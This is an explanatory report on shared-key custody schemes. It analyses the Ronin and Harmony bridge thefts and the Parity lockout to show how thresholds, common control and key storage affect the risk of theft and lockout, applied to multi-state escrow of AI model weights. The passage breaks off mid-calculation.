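# Multisignature bridge thefts and permanently frozen funds: lessons for shared control of AI model weights

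## How shared-key custody works and the two ways it fails

In shared-key custody, several people or organisations each keep a key to a digital asset or secret, and a fixed number of them must act together to move or read it. Cryptocurrency firms hold large sums this way, and outsiders can study their failures in detail because the transactions are recorded on public ledgers. In 2022 thieves collected enough keys to empty the Ronin and Harmony bridges, and in 2017 a fault in shared code froze money in Parity wallets whose owners still had valid keys. The same rule would apply if several states jointly held the key to an encrypted AI model.

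### Keys, signatures and smart contracts

A private key is a secret number that lets its holder sign a transaction or decrypt data. Each private key has a matching public key that is open to everyone. To sign a message, the holder computes a number, called a signature, from the message and the private key. Anyone can then check the signature with the public key.

*Threshold Schemes for Cryptographic Primitives* (Brandão, Mouha and Vassilev, 2019), written for the US standards institute NIST, uses the RSA scheme as its example. Suppose the public key is the pair 33 and 3, and the private key is 7. To sign the message 2, the holder raises 2 to the seventh power and divides by 33. The remainder, 29, is the signature. The checker cubes 29, divides by 33 and gets a remainder of 2, which matches the message. Anyone could work out the private key from numbers this small, so real RSA keys run to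 hundreds of digits. Bitcoin and Ethereum, the two best-known blockchains, have long relied on a different scheme built on elliptic curves, but the private key still signs and the public key still checks the signature.

A blockchain is a ledger that many computers share and add to by fixed rules. It checks only signatures, so it cannot tell a rightful holder from a thief. On some blockchains, including Ethereum, users can also store programs called smart contracts, which hold funds and release them by fixed rules, for instance when they receive certain signatures.

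### One withdrawal across a bridge

A bridge is a system that locks or releases assets on one blockchain according to events on another. One chain cannot read the other, so, as Ahmadvand, Dobaczewski and Bouzerand (2026), in *Lessons Not Learned*, explain, it has to trust someone's report of what happened there. In many bridges the reporters are validators, meaning parties or servers whose signatures count towards the bridge's threshold. (On many blockchains the same word also names the computers that add new blocks, and one server may do both jobs.)

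Suppose a user has deposited ten ether, Ethereum's currency, in the bridge's contract on Ethereum. A second contract, on another chain, has issued ten tokens that stand for the deposit. The user now wants the ether back. Belenkov, Callens and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a review of bridge thefts, and Azad, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hedge Funds on a Swamp*, describe much the same route:

1. The user signs a transaction that hands the ten tokens to the contract on the second chain, and that contract destroys ("burns") them.
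2. The contract writes a log entry, which programs outside the chain can monitor.
3. Each validator's server picks up the entry, waits until the second chain has settled it beyond reversal, and signs a short statement that the burn took place.
4. Someone carries the signatures to Ethereum. In some bridges a relay service does this. In Ronin's, according to the project's own documentation as the software index Ecosyste.ms reproduces it, users collect the signatures and claim the funds themselves.
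5. The contract on Ethereum compares the signatures with its list of validators, counts the valid ones and, if there are enough, releases the ether less fees.

Only the final signature count protects the deposits. The Ethereum contract cannot read the second chain, so anyone who holds enough validator keys can sign a statement about a burn that never happened and withdraw deposits. Ahmadvand and colleagues stress that Ronin's contract worked as programmed when it paid out on five valid signatures of nine. The deposits are also unusually concentrated. Belenkov and colleagues point out that a common design locks a bridge's deposits in only one or two contracts.

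### Three ways to build the rule

The release rule in such a contract is an m-of-n threshold, meaning any m of n keys, or shares of a key, are enough to act. Engineers can build the rule in several ways, which differ considerably in what an outside checker can see.

In a multisig, each of n holders has a separate private key, and a wallet or contract acts only after it has counted m valid signatures. An outsider can therefore usually read the rule, the list of public keys and the keys that signed each release. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* (2026) describes the arrangement as public code applied to public identities. Ray and Saraswathi's *Optimal Threshold Signatures in Bitcoin* (2025) recounts that Bitcoin's older multisigs also disclosed m and n. Taproot, a 2021 upgrade, lets users conceal both numbers. Even in the most open multisig, public keys don't identify their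 holders, so an outsider who sees nine keys on the chain can't tell from them whether nine people hold them.

In a threshold signature scheme, n holders have shares of one private key, and any m of them can jointly compute one signature, which usually looks to an outsider like a single person's. The toy key from above shows how they can sign without ever assembling the key. Someone splits the 7 into 4, 9 and 14. These add up to 27, which is equivalent to 7 here because exponents repeat every 20. Each holder raises 2 to their own share and divides by 33, which gives remainders of 16, 17 and 16. The product of these remainders, divided by 33, leaves 29, the same signature as before. This version needs all three holders; versions that need only m of n use more elaborate arithmetic. Whoever splits the key sees all of it, but Brandão and colleagues describe schemes in which the holders generate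 their shares jointly, so nobody sees the whole key.

According to *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (2026), a multisig contract enforces the quorum on the chain, while a threshold signature scheme uses cryptography to enforce it off the chain. Not every threshold scheme hides who signed. *Decentralized Threshold Signatures with Dynamically Private Accountability* (2023) distinguishes schemes whose signatures reveal every signer from schemes that reveal nothing about the signers or the threshold. Holders can also change the number of required signers without any transaction, according to *Evolving Bitcoin Custody* (2023). This is convenient for the holders, but anyone checking the arrangement may get no notice that the number has dropped from five to two.

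In secret sharing for decryption, n holders keep shares of a decryption key, and any m of them can recover the key and open the file. No ledger has to record this, so outsiders may not see it happen. The technique goes back to *How to Share a Secret* (Shamir, 1979), which starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists and a cabinet that should open only when at least six of them are present. Ordinary padlocks would require 462 locks and 252 keys for each scientist, whereas Shamir's scheme gives each holder one point on a curve.

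For a 2-of-3 rule, the curve is a straight line. Suppose the secret is 5, the randomly chosen slope is 3, and all arithmetic uses remainders after division by 17. The line then has heights 8, 11 and 14 at positions 1, 2 and 3, and each holder receives one of these points. Any two points determine the line, and its height at position 0 is the secret. A holder with only one point learns nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 16, exactly one line passes through that point. A higher threshold requires a curve that takes more points to determine, such as a parabola for a threshold of three.

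Recovering a key this way requires a machine to hold the whole key briefly. In Shamir's own example, a machine reads three executives' magnetic cards, builds a temporary copy of a company's cheque-signing key and then destroys the copy. Holders can avoid assembling the key by decrypting jointly, as they would sign jointly, and NIST (2025) counts decryption among the operations that a threshold scheme can distribute. Official guidance on such schemes is still at an early stage. *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026) invited submissions in January, and NIST scheduled 24 preview talks between 30 September and 13 October 2026.

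### Counting to theft and to lockout

A thief needs m of the n keys. Lockout means that all rightful holders lose access, whether or not anyone has stolen anything. It happens once n − m + 1 keys are lost, because only m − 1 remain, one fewer than the holders need to act.

| Rule | Stolen keys needed for theft | Lost keys needed for lockout |
|---|---|---|
| 5-of-9 | 5 | 5 |
| 2-of-5 | 2 | 4 |
| 8-of-9 | 8 | 2 |
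| 1-of-5 | 1 | 5 |
| 5-of-5 | 5 | 1 |

In each row, the number of keys a thief needs and the number of lost keys that causes a lockout add up to n + 1. If the total number of keys stays fixed, raising the threshold by one means a thief needs one more key, but losing one fewer is enough to lock the owners out. Under a 2-of-5 rule, the owners can lose three keys and still move the money, but a thief needs only two. Under 8-of-9, a thief has to break into eight of the nine holders, but two failed hard drives without backups are enough to freeze the money.

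The 5-of-9 rule follows Shamir's recommendation for robust key management, n = 2m − 1, where n is the total number of shares and m is the number needed for access. If four shares are destroyed and intruders copy four of the remaining five, the owners still have access and the intruders do not.

Adding keys without raising the threshold makes theft easier in a way the table does not show. Going from 2-of-3 to 2-of-5 raises the lockout count from 2 to 4 and leaves the theft count at 2, but a thief can now choose among ten pairs of keys instead of three. For similar reasons, Brandão and colleagues warn that every extra share increases the attack surface, and that a higher threshold does not directly mean higher security.

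Whether a compromised or lost key counts towards theft, lockout or both also depends on what happened to it. A copied key counts only towards theft, because its owner can still use it, while a destroyed key counts only towards lockout. A key counts towards both if someone seizes the sole copy or its holder joins the attackers. For threshold signatures, the lockout count is a best case. Brandão and colleagues say that availability can "ideally" survive n − m failures, because in some schemes a single holder can spoil the joint result by submitting a wrong share. A multisig contract checks each signature separately, so it can ignore a bad one.

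Ray and Saraswathi treat the choice of threshold as an optimisation problem. Write τ for the ratio m/n, p for the probability that the owner can muster enough keys, q for the probability that an attacker can, and V for the value at stake. The owner loses V if locked out, and on average half of V if both sides can sign, since they assume that a coin toss settles who gets the money. The expected loss is

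V(1 − p) + Vpq/2.

Ray and Saraswathi let both probabilities fall as the threshold τ, the fraction of keys required, rises. They set p = 1 − aτ²/2 and q = 1 − bτ²/2, and find the lowest expected loss at τ = √((b − a)/(ab)). Their illustrative values, a = 1 and b = 2.5, give a threshold of about 0.77, close to a 7-of-9 rule. Better protection against thieves (a larger b) justifies a higher threshold. Better backups (a smaller a) do too, because an owner who rarely loses keys can require more of them with less risk of being locked out. These relationships are more useful than the 0.77 figure, because the curves were chosen for convenience and not fitted to data. The model also uses only the ratio of keys required, so 2-of-3 and 4-of-6 are equivalent in it, although a thief needs two keys under the first rule and four under the second.

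### What the counts assume

Both counts assume that the keys are independent and that the program around them works.

Independence here describes the people and machines behind the keys. An independent controller is a party whose keys nobody can use or disable by breaching any other party in the scheme. Shared dependencies and delegation both undermine independence. A shared dependency is anything several holders rely on, such as the same operator, cloud account, data feed or program. Delegation gives one party permission to sign, or to obtain signatures, on another's behalf.

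As a hypothetical example, if each of nine keys has a 1% chance of being stolen in a given year, independently of the others, a thief has about one chance in 82 million of collecting the five needed. If one operator keeps all nine keys on a single system with a 1% chance of a breach, the thief's chance is one in a hundred. The contract requires five signatures in both cases, and the two arrangements can look the same on the chain. Storing keys together raises the risk of lockout in the same way, because the closure of one cloud account can make all nine inaccessible.

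Some designers try to strengthen a scheme by requiring more than signatures. *Threshold Authorization Without Threshold Signatures* proposes a second check based on separate secret material, so that a thief with m signing keys would still fail. This protection depends on the holders storing that material apart from their signing keys.

If the program is faulty, the number of keys may not matter. Ahmadvand and colleagues report that an error in the Wormhole bridge's signature check let an attacker create tokens without valid signatures, even though every signer's key stayed safe. Bridges that replace trusted signers with mathematical proofs face the same danger. Belenkov and colleagues describe how an attacker got a crafted proof past a faulty check at the Binance Bridge in October 2022, causing a loss of almost $600 million. Neither attacker needed a validator's key. Parity's owners were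 locked out although no keys had been lost. The key counts are therefore upper limits. Stealing m keys is always enough for theft and losing n − m + 1 is always enough for lockout, but either may happen with fewer.

### Weight escrow

The weights of an AI model are the numbers that training produces, and anyone with a copy and enough computing power can run the model. Weight escrow means keeping those weights encrypted so that the parties can decrypt them only under agreed conditions, here when several states act jointly. Shamir's method applies directly, with the states encrypting the file and dividing the key into shares. Suppose nine states hold one share each, any five shares open the file, and one state joined because the others promised it access. That state has as much reason to fear a lockout as a theft, and it cannot prevent either by itself. In a theft, five of the other shares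 are used to open the file without it, either by an intruder who has stolen them or by five governments that pool them in breach of the agreement. The damage would be permanent, since nobody can recall a copy of the weights once it is out. In a lockout, five of the other states lose their shares, destroy them or refuse to use them, and the state loses its promised access because the remaining four shares, including its own, cannot open the file.

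## Counting who controls the keys: the Ronin theft

The Ronin bridge had the same 5-of-9 rule as the nine-state escrow described above. In March 2022 thieves used five valid signatures to withdraw about $620 million from it. They had to break into only one company, because that company could obtain signatures from five of the nine keys.

### One break-in, five signatures

Sky Mavis, the studio behind the online game Axie Infinity, built the Ronin blockchain because Ethereum was too slow and expensive for a game. Molly White, who writes about the cryptocurrency industry, explains that Ronin was a sidechain, a separate blockchain based on the same protocol as Ethereum. In March 2022, known and trusted parties ran its nine validators.

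Sky Mavis published two accounts of the theft. It posted Ronin's *Community Alert* (2022) on 29 March and updated it until 28 June. The second, Ronin's *Back to Building*, is a post-mortem, which The Block's *Sky Mavis plans to become a 'zero-trust organization'* (2022) dates to 27 April. Together they give this sequence:

1. In November 2021 Ronin had so many users that Sky Mavis asked Axie DAO, an organisation associated with the game, to help it distribute free transactions. Axie DAO ran one of the nine validators. It put Sky Mavis on an allowlist, a list of parties with permission, so that the company could sign various transactions on its behalf.
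2. In December 2021 the arrangement ended, but nobody revoked the permission.
3. Attackers were constantly sending Sky Mavis staff deceptive messages tailored to the recipient, and one employee fell for the trick. Through that employee's access the attackers got into the company's systems and took control of its four validators.
4. Four signatures were one too few. The attackers then found that they could get the fifth, from Axie DAO's validator, through Sky Mavis's "gas-free RPC node", a server that passed on users' transactions without charging them a fee.
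5. On 23 March 2022 they forged two withdrawals, which together took 173,600 ether and 25.5 million USDC, a token designed to stay at one dollar.

Sky Mavis noticed six days later, when a user could not withdraw 5,000 ether.

Each account is inconsistent about the fifth key, stating in one place that the attackers had five private keys and in another that they used the server to get Axie DAO's signature. The Block's reporter described four stolen keys and a fifth validator compromised through a "gas-free signature". That version is more likely, because attackers who already had Axie DAO's key would not have needed the server or the old permission. The difference affects the repair, because a thief can use a stolen key until it is removed from the contract's list of validators, whereas revoking the permission would have stopped someone who could only request signatures.

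Sky Mavis also described the allowlist in two ways. According to the main text of Ronin's alert, Axie DAO had allowlisted Sky Mavis, but according to the question-and-answer section, the remaining entry was the internet address of Axie DAO's own validator. Under either description, a breach at Sky Mavis was enough to produce Axie DAO's signature.

Estimates of the loss differ because most of it was in ether, whose dollar price changes. Yavas and Brömme (2026), in *Bridging the Cybersecurity Gap Between Web2 and Web3*, put it at about $615 million. The FBI put it at $620 million (UPI, 2022). Locke (2022), in *Hackers just stole more than a half billion dollars*, gave $622 million, and The Block's *From hack to OP Stack* (2026) gave $625 million. Subtracting the 25.5 million USDC from each figure and dividing the rest by the 173,600 ether stolen gives the ether price it implies. The lowest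 estimate implies about $3,396 and the highest about $3,453, so a price difference of less than 2% accounts for the $10 million gap.

Sky Mavis required only five of nine signatures because, it said, some nodes had failed to catch up with the chain or had got stuck while synchronising. A validator cannot confirm a burn until it has caught up with that part of the chain, so the 5-of-9 rule guarded against lockout by allowing withdrawals to continue with up to four validators behind. But Sky Mavis ran four of the validators itself, so a thief who breached the company would need only one more signature.

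### How to count controllers

To find out how many break-ins a theft would take, a checker has to work from the parties behind the keys:

1. For each key, list everyone who can produce a signature with it. This includes the owner, anyone who administers the machine it is on, and anyone with delegated permission.
2. Turn the list round, so that each party has beside it all the keys that a breach of that party would make usable.
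3. Find the smallest group of parties whose keys together reach m, counting each key once.

The table below shows who controlled Ronin's validator keys in March 2022. Neither of Sky Mavis's accounts names the operators of the other four validators, so each operator is assumed to have been independent and to have had one key.

| Party | Keys it owned | Keys it could use |
|---|---|---|
| Sky Mavis | 4 | 5 |
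| Axie DAO | 1 | 1 |
| Four other operators | 1 each | 1 each |

The smallest group that owned five keys was Sky Mavis and any one other operator, but Sky Mavis could use five by itself. The last column adds up to ten because two parties could use Axie DAO's key. Even without the forgotten permission, a thief would have had to breach only two organisations, not the five that the rule suggests.

If no key appears beside more than one party, a checker can do the third step by counting keys party by party, from the party with the most keys to the one with the fewest, until the total reaches m. If parties share keys, this method can give too high a number. For example, a release might need all six keys, where party A can use keys 1, 2, 3 and 4, party B can use 1, 2 and 5, and party C can use 3, 4 and 6. Starting with A leads to a group of three, but B and C together have all six keys. With nine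 or even twenty keys, a checker can try every pair of parties, then every group of three, and so on.

Some schemes give validators unequal votes. Ronin's bridge later adopted one. Beosin, which audited the bridge in August 2024, describes a withdrawal as ready once its signatures carry enough weight. For these schemes, the checker uses the same method but adds up weights instead of keys.

Lockout has to be counted separately from theft, because a delegated key, like a copied one, still works for its owner. If Sky Mavis had lost all its servers, it would have lost four keys, but Axie DAO and the other four operators could still have supplied the five signatures. Sky Mavis's permission to use Axie DAO's key reduced the number of parties a thief had to compromise from two to one, but two parties still had to fail before the owners were locked out.

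If Axie DAO had handed over the only copy of its key, losing Sky Mavis's servers alone would have caused a lockout. So a checker needs to know whether a delegate has permission to request signatures, a copy of the key, or the only copy.

A forgotten delegation like Ronin's is easy to miss because it does not interfere with normal work. Axie DAO's validator could still sign, and the nine public keys in the contract stayed the same, so outsiders monitoring the contract could not have detected the problem. Someone had to inspect the permissions on the servers to find it. A permission set to expire in December 2021 would have ended without anyone having to remember to revoke it.

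### How common control changes the odds

The earlier example, with a 1% risk, compared nine independent keys with nine kept by one operator. Ronin fell between the two. Suppose that each key has a 5% chance of being stolen over some period, independently of the others. The 5% is only an illustration, since nobody has measured the rate for Ronin's validators. The chance that exactly k keys fall is the number of ways to choose k keys out of nine, times 0.05 to the power k, times 0.95 to the power 9 − k. For five keys this gives

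126 × 0.05⁵ × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.0000321.

Adding the much smaller chances for six, seven, eight and nine keys brings the total to about 0.0000332, or roughly one chance in 30,000.

Now suppose one organisation can use five of the keys and has the same 5% chance of a breach. The chance of theft is then at least 5%, about 1,500 times higher.

Ronin reached that position in two steps, and the first did most of the damage. Suppose Sky Mavis's four keys fall together with a probability of 5%, the other five keys are independent, and nobody has delegated anything. A thief who breaches Sky Mavis still needs one of the other five, and the chance that at least one of them falls is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 22.6%. Multiplying the two gives about 1.13%. (A thief could also collect all five of the other keys, but that is so unlikely that it does not affect the result.)

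| Arrangement, all under a 5-of-9 rule | Parties to breach | Chance of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Nine independent keys | 5 | 0.0033% |
| Four keys at one company, five independent | 2 | 1.13% |
| The same, with one more key delegated to that company | 1 | 5.0% |

Putting four keys in one company multiplied the risk of theft by about 340, and the delegation multiplied it by a further 4.4. Even if Axie DAO had revoked its permission on time, the risk would still have been hundreds of times higher than with nine independent keys.

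The 1,500-fold gap depends heavily on the assumed 5%. At 1%, as in the earlier example, common control of five keys makes theft about 820,000 times more likely, and at 20% only about ten times. Independence therefore matters more when each key is better protected, because five well-guarded keys are very unlikely to be compromised separately. If the operators share any dependency, the figures in the first two rows are too low.

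### Was the validator set too small?

On 31 March 2022 Ronin wrote that "the root cause of our attack was the small validator set". Yavas and Brömme, who classify the failures behind three large cryptocurrency thefts, blame the concentration of operational authority and of key material that attackers could reach by a single path. They worked from public documents, including Sky Mavis's post-mortem, so they offer a different interpretation of the company's facts but no new evidence about the break-in. Azad and colleagues' list of recurring flaws in bridge design similarly includes assumptions about how far validators can be trusted.

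One way to test the two explanations is to imagine the same break-in at Sky Mavis with one feature of the bridge changed at a time.

| Change | Signatures the thief gets | Signatures needed | Theft succeeds? |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 | Yes |
| Axie DAO revokes its permission | 4 | 5 | No |
| Sky Mavis passes three of its four keys to independent operators | 2 | 5 | No |
| Two independent validators join, threshold stays at five | 5 | 5 | Yes |
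| Twelve independent validators join, majority required | 5 | 11 | No |
| Twelve validators join, all run by Sky Mavis, majority required | 17 | 11 | Yes |

The company's explanation is partly right. With 21 validators and a majority rule, five signatures would have been six short, provided that independent parties ran the new validators. But adding validators does not help if the threshold stays the same or if the same company runs the new ones. Common control is the better explanation, because reducing it would have stopped this break-in even with only nine validators. An outsider who hears that a scheme has grown from nine keys to 21 should ask who controls the twelve new keys and whether the threshold has risen with the total.

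On the day it discovered the theft, Sky Mavis raised the threshold from five to eight of the nine keys. If the old permission had still been open, a thief would have needed to compromise Sky Mavis and three other operators. At the illustrative 5% per operator, the chance of that was about 0.0024%. Without the permission, a thief would have needed Sky Mavis and four others. The higher threshold made up for Sky Mavis's control of several keys, but withdrawals could now stop if any two keys were unavailable.

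Two days later Sky Mavis had replaced all its old validators and was moving its nodes to infrastructure separate from the breached systems. By the time of the post-mortem there were 11 validators, and the company planned to have 21 within three months and more than 100 in the long run. Ronin said in the post-mortem that adding validator nodes had fixed the vulnerability. This repeats the reasoning of the March diagnosis and is open to the same objection. To guard against further break-ins, Sky Mavis also increased staff training, introduced devices reserved for work, hired outside security firms, and offered up to $1 million to people who reported flaws. In the calculation above, these measures lower the 5% but leave the number of parties unchanged.

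On 14 April 2022 the FBI attributed the theft to Lazarus Group and APT38, two names for hackers who work for the North Korean government, and the US Treasury sanctioned the address that had received the money. By then Sky Mavis had raised $150 million, about a quarter of the loss, in a funding round led by Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The company promised to reimburse users in full by adding its own funds, Axie Infinity's funds and the core team's personal money. The Block reports that US law enforcement and the analysis firm Chainalysis recovered $30 million, and that Norway returned a further $5.7 million in 2024.

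Sky Mavis scheduled the bridge's reopening for 28 June 2022, after one internal and two external audits.

### August 2024: an upgrade removes the threshold

Two years later, the bridge paid out about $12 million without anyone stealing a key. By then, a withdrawal normally needed approval from at least 70% of the bridge's validators, now called operators, according to *Introduction to Ronin Network Bridge*, an analysis by the security auditor Three Sigma.

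On 6 August 2024 the Ronin team upgraded the bridge's contracts. Rekt's *Ronin Network*, which draws on an analysis by the security firm Verichains, traces the fault to a skipped set-up function. The upgrade took one contract from version 2 straight to version 4, and each new version had its own function for filling in certain stored values. The team ran the one for version 4 but not the one for version 3, which should have recorded the operators' total voting weight. The total stayed at its default of zero, so the minimum weight for a withdrawal, set at 70% of the total, was also zero. According to Three Sigma, the contract would then accept any signature.

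Operators of MEV bots were the first to take advantage. These automated trading programs search blockchains for profitable transactions and try to make them before anyone else. The Block's *Ronin bridge pauses amid $11.8 million outflow to MEV bot white hats* reports that the Ronin team negotiated with the operators and believed they were acting in good faith. The same day, Ronin (2024) announced that the operators had returned about $10 million in ether and that it expected the USDC back within hours. It paid them a $500,000 reward. Coinspeaker's *Ronin Network Reopens Bridge after $10M Exploit in August* puts the assets at risk at more than $850 million. The bridge reopened the following month after outside audits.

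A count of controllers made the day before the upgrade would have been correct but given no warning, because the upgrade reduced the number of parties a thief had to breach to zero. The method therefore needs a fourth step, listing everyone who can change the contract. Ronin's operators had approved the upgrade through the bridge's own governance process, and a group that can replace the program can also replace the threshold. When a contract has upgrade keys, a checker should count them the same way as the signing keys and take the lower result as the number of break-ins a thief needs.

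### Who can release the money now

After the 2024 incident, Ronin said it wanted to move the bridge away from its existing structure. In October 2024 its validators chose a replacement run by outsiders, Chainlink's Cross-Chain Interoperability Protocol (CCIP). Ronin reported ten votes for Chainlink, three for LayerZero and none for Axelar. The transfer finished in April 2025 and involved an estimated $450 million or more.

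Chainlink's *CCIP Architecture* explains that one operator can run several nodes in different networks, so the number of nodes may overstate the number of companies that control CCIP. In the original design, different operators ran the networks that processed transfers and the network that monitored them. Chainlink also wrote the software for each in a separate code base, so that one programming error was less likely to affect both.

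Chainlink has since changed the design. According to the infrastructure company Matrixed.Link, version 2.0 went live on 28 September 2026, with a default committee of 16 independent node operators for every route between two chains. Chainlink also promises at least 16 independent operators on every route, though their independence is the company's own claim. The number of break-ins needed for a theft depends on how many of the 16 have to sign and on what those operators share.

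In May 2026 Ronin changed again, from a sidechain to a "Layer 2", a blockchain that processes its own transactions but records the results on Ethereum. The change came with a new official bridge, but L2BEAT's *Ronin*, a page by a group that monitors such systems, showed that this bridge was empty in October 2026. Users' assets were in the Chainlink contracts, which held 12 tokens, and in the old bridge. The old bridge still held some leftover deposits, although Ronin had announced in April 2025 that all its tokens had moved. L2BEAT warns that part of the page may be out of date because of recent changes.

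Its list of permissions shows why the fourth step matters. Withdrawals from the old bridge still need a weighted vote of the operators. But a separate 3-of-5 multisig can replace the contract that manages those votes, and that contract can in turn replace the program that holds the deposits. Neither change involves a waiting period. Someone who controlled three of those five keys could therefore rewrite the rules and take the remaining deposits without persuading or breaching any operator.

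Ronin and Conduit, the company that carried out the May 2026 migration, share a 5-of-6 multisig that controls the contracts of the new, empty bridge. This multisig, too, can change the contracts without delay. A thief has to breach both companies unless one of them holds five of the six keys, in which case breaching that company is enough.

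## Setting the threshold and storing the keys: the Harmony theft

Ronin's attackers needed five signatures and got all of them through one company. Three months later, on 23 June 2022, an attacker needed only two signatures to take about $100 million from the Horizon bridge, which linked Ethereum and BNB Chain to the blockchain of Harmony, a Californian startup. Harmony later said it had encrypted its signing keys twice and kept them on separate machines, but the attacker still obtained two of them.

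### Two signatures

CertiK's *Harmony Incident Analysis*, by a blockchain security firm, follows the first payment through the contracts:

1. From an address that the multisig contract recognised as an owner, the attacker submitted a payment, which the contract numbered 21106.
2. The attacker then confirmed payment 21106, again with an owner's authority.
3. The multisig called the contract that held the bridge's ether, and passed on an amount, a recipient and a receipt number.
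4. That contract sent 13,100 ether to the attacker.

The attacker repeated these steps for other tokens. CertiK counted twelve transactions, ranging from $49,178 to more than $41 million and totaling about $97 million, out of roughly $330 million in the bridge. Rekt's *Harmony Bridge* names the two owner addresses the attacker controlled and reports that the attacker also took 5,000 BNB and 640,000 BUSD (a dollar token like USDC) on BNB Chain. *Kill Chain* (Howard, 2026) gives an estimate of 64,000 affected wallets. Harmony announced the theft more than 14 hours after it began.

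### Four keys or five

Accounts differ on how many keys there were. Mudit Gupta, chief information security officer of Polygon, another blockchain company, called the bridge "essentially a 2 of 5 multi-sig" in The Block's *Harmony's $100 million hacker took control of its multi-signature wallet, analysts say*. Rekt and the security firm Halborn also give five. PeckShield, a security firm that Harmony had asked for help, said four in both *FBI investigating $100 million theft from blockchain company Harmony* (The Record, 2022) and *Hackers just stole $100 million in crypto from Harmony's Horizon bridge* (Kharif and Shukla, 2022).

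The contract is better evidence than any of these accounts. Ahmadvand and colleagues read its settings from before the theft and found that it required two signatures of four. Harmony switched to five keys soon after the theft, which may explain the other figure. A thief needed two keys in either case, though a fifth key would have given more pairs to choose from.

### What outsiders could see

The two-of-four rule was public, so people could object to it before anyone exploited it. On 1 April 2022, three days after Ronin disclosed its own theft, someone posting as Ape Dev asked whether Harmony kept its keys in hardware security modules, which sign internally and do not release the key. In the same post, they asked how the validators worked and whether anyone had audited their code, which PeckShield's audit of the bridge seemed to have left out. The Record also quotes a warning that the compromise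 of two of the four signers would lead to "another 9 figure hack". Harmony kept the threshold at two until the theft twelve weeks later.

Ronin's weakness was harder to spot than Horizon's. Outsiders could read the 5-of-9 rule, but the contract did not show that Sky Mavis could use five of the keys. Ahmadvand and colleagues' scheme for grading bridges has the same difficulty. It gives the lowest grade to any threshold of half the keys or fewer, including Horizon's 2-of-4 rule, and a program can check this from the contract. The scheme assesses the signers' independence separately, which often takes evidence from outside the blockchain.

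Ahmadvand and colleagues classify 29 bridge incidents as set-up failures rather than code failures. They report that in 21 of them, the weakness was visible in chain data beforehand. Ronin must be one of the 21, because it is not among the eight exceptions they list. But their evidence about Ronin is the post-mortem that Sky Mavis published after the theft, so 21 probably overstates how many of the weaknesses outsiders could have found in advance.

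Horizon's critics could see the low threshold only because the bridge used a multisig. A threshold signature scheme would usually have hidden it.

### Harmony's account of its storage

In the days after the theft, Harmony's founder, Stephen Tse, said investigators had found evidence that someone had obtained private keys, but no breach of the bridge's contracts. Crypto News Australia's *Harmony Protocol's Multi-Sig Wallet Compromised in $100 Million Heist* quotes his statement that Harmony stored the keys itself. It had encrypted them with both a passphrase and a key management service, which holds encryption keys and uses them on request for software with the right credentials. Tse added that "no single machine had access to multiple plaintext keys", meaning unencrypted keys. The attacker still decrypted "a number of these keys", according to Harmony's update, which Security Affairs quotes.

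Double encryption helps against someone who copies a file from a disk, because the file is useless without both the passphrase and the service. It is much weaker against someone who controls the running server. A bridge has to approve withdrawals at any hour, so its servers normally sign without a person present, and each server must be able to get the passphrase and the service's permission on its own. An intruder with the same access can do the same, or wait until the server has decrypted the key and copy it from memory.

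With one usable key per machine, the intruder has to do this twice. That is a real obstacle if different organisations run the machines, but inside one company, an engineer may be able to log in to both, or one account may control the permissions for both keys. The table shows how each of Harmony's protections could fail in this way, though nobody has established which route the attacker took.

| Protection | Whom it stops | How an intruder inside the company could get past it |
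|---|---|---|
| Passphrase | Someone who has copied the encrypted key | Read the passphrase where the server gets it |
| Key management service | Someone who has the encrypted key and the passphrase | Send a request with the server's credentials |
| One usable key per machine | Someone who has breached one server | Use an administrator's access to reach another |
| Two required signatures | Someone who has one key | Repeat the steps for a second key |

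A hardware security module would have stopped the intruder from copying a key. But an intruder who controlled the server could still have obtained signatures by sending requests to the device, much as Ronin's attackers obtained Axie DAO's signature.

Harmony later published a longer reconstruction, which Howard examines. It begins with server logs of attackers studying the bridge's software from 2 June. On 17 June the attackers tricked at least one developer into installing malicious software on a laptop. Harmony thought they had used this software to read staff chats about operating the bridge, to get unpublished code for its infrastructure, or both. Harmony also described a flaw, dated 18 June, in a software package on an internal service, and believed that this gave the attackers the address of every server in its private cloud. The attackers then gained hidden access to one or more servers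 and made the withdrawals on 23 June.

Howard points out that Harmony is the only source for everything before the withdrawals. Two outside assessments fit its account of the first step. AMBCrypto's *Harmony, North Korea, Lazarus* quotes the analysis firm Elliptic, which thought the attackers had probably deceived Harmony staff. SoS-VO's *FBI Says North Korean Hackers Behind $100 Million Horizon Bridge Crypto Theft* reports that the FBI connected the theft to TraderTraitor, a campaign in which hackers persuade employees of cryptocurrency companies to download rogue applications. Neither assessment explains how the attackers got from a developer's laptop to two decrypted keys.

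### Gupta's competing explanation

Gupta suggested a simpler route the day after the theft, before Harmony had explained it. Digital Money Box's *Harmony's $100M Hack Was Due to a Compromised Multi-Sig Scheme, Says Analyst* quotes his view that the two addresses were "likely hot wallets", wallets whose keys are kept on internet-connected machines so that they can sign automatically. He thought the attacker had broken into the server or servers, either with a stolen login key or by deceiving someone, and found the signing keys there in plaintext. Gupta was inferring this from outside Harmony, and he presented the main points as likely, not established.

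In both his explanation and Harmony's, the attacker took keys from machines that the company ran. Harmony's statement also implies that some machines could each use one key in plaintext, which a server must do to sign. The explanations differ on whether the keys were also stored unencrypted and whether one machine could reach both keys.

Someone designing a similar scheme would draw different lessons from the two versions. If Gupta was right, Harmony had skipped basic precautions, and encrypting and separating the keys might have stopped the theft. If Harmony was right, it had already done both, so the remaining remedy was to give the keys to other organisations. Halborn accepts Harmony's description of the storage, yet recommends separate systems and unique passphrases for each key. Harmony said it already had separate systems, so the recommendation would also need to include separate administrators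 and owners.

Nobody outside Harmony has shown how the attacker got the passphrases or got past the key management service, whether the two keys came from one server or two, or how many keys Harmony meant by "a number". Four years after the theft, Howard still considered much of the public account incomplete or speculative.

### Would four signatures have been enough?

After the theft, Harmony moved the Ethereum side of the bridge to a 4-of-5 multisig, according to a company statement quoted by CryptoPotato. How much safer this made the money depends on who held the five keys, and Harmony did not name the keyholders in the statement.

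Take the widely reported 2-of-5 rule first, and suppose again that each key has an independent 5% chance of being stolen over some period. A theft fails if the thief gets no keys or only one. The chance of theft is therefore

1 − 0.95⁵ − 5 × 0.05 × 0.95⁴ ≈ 0.0226,

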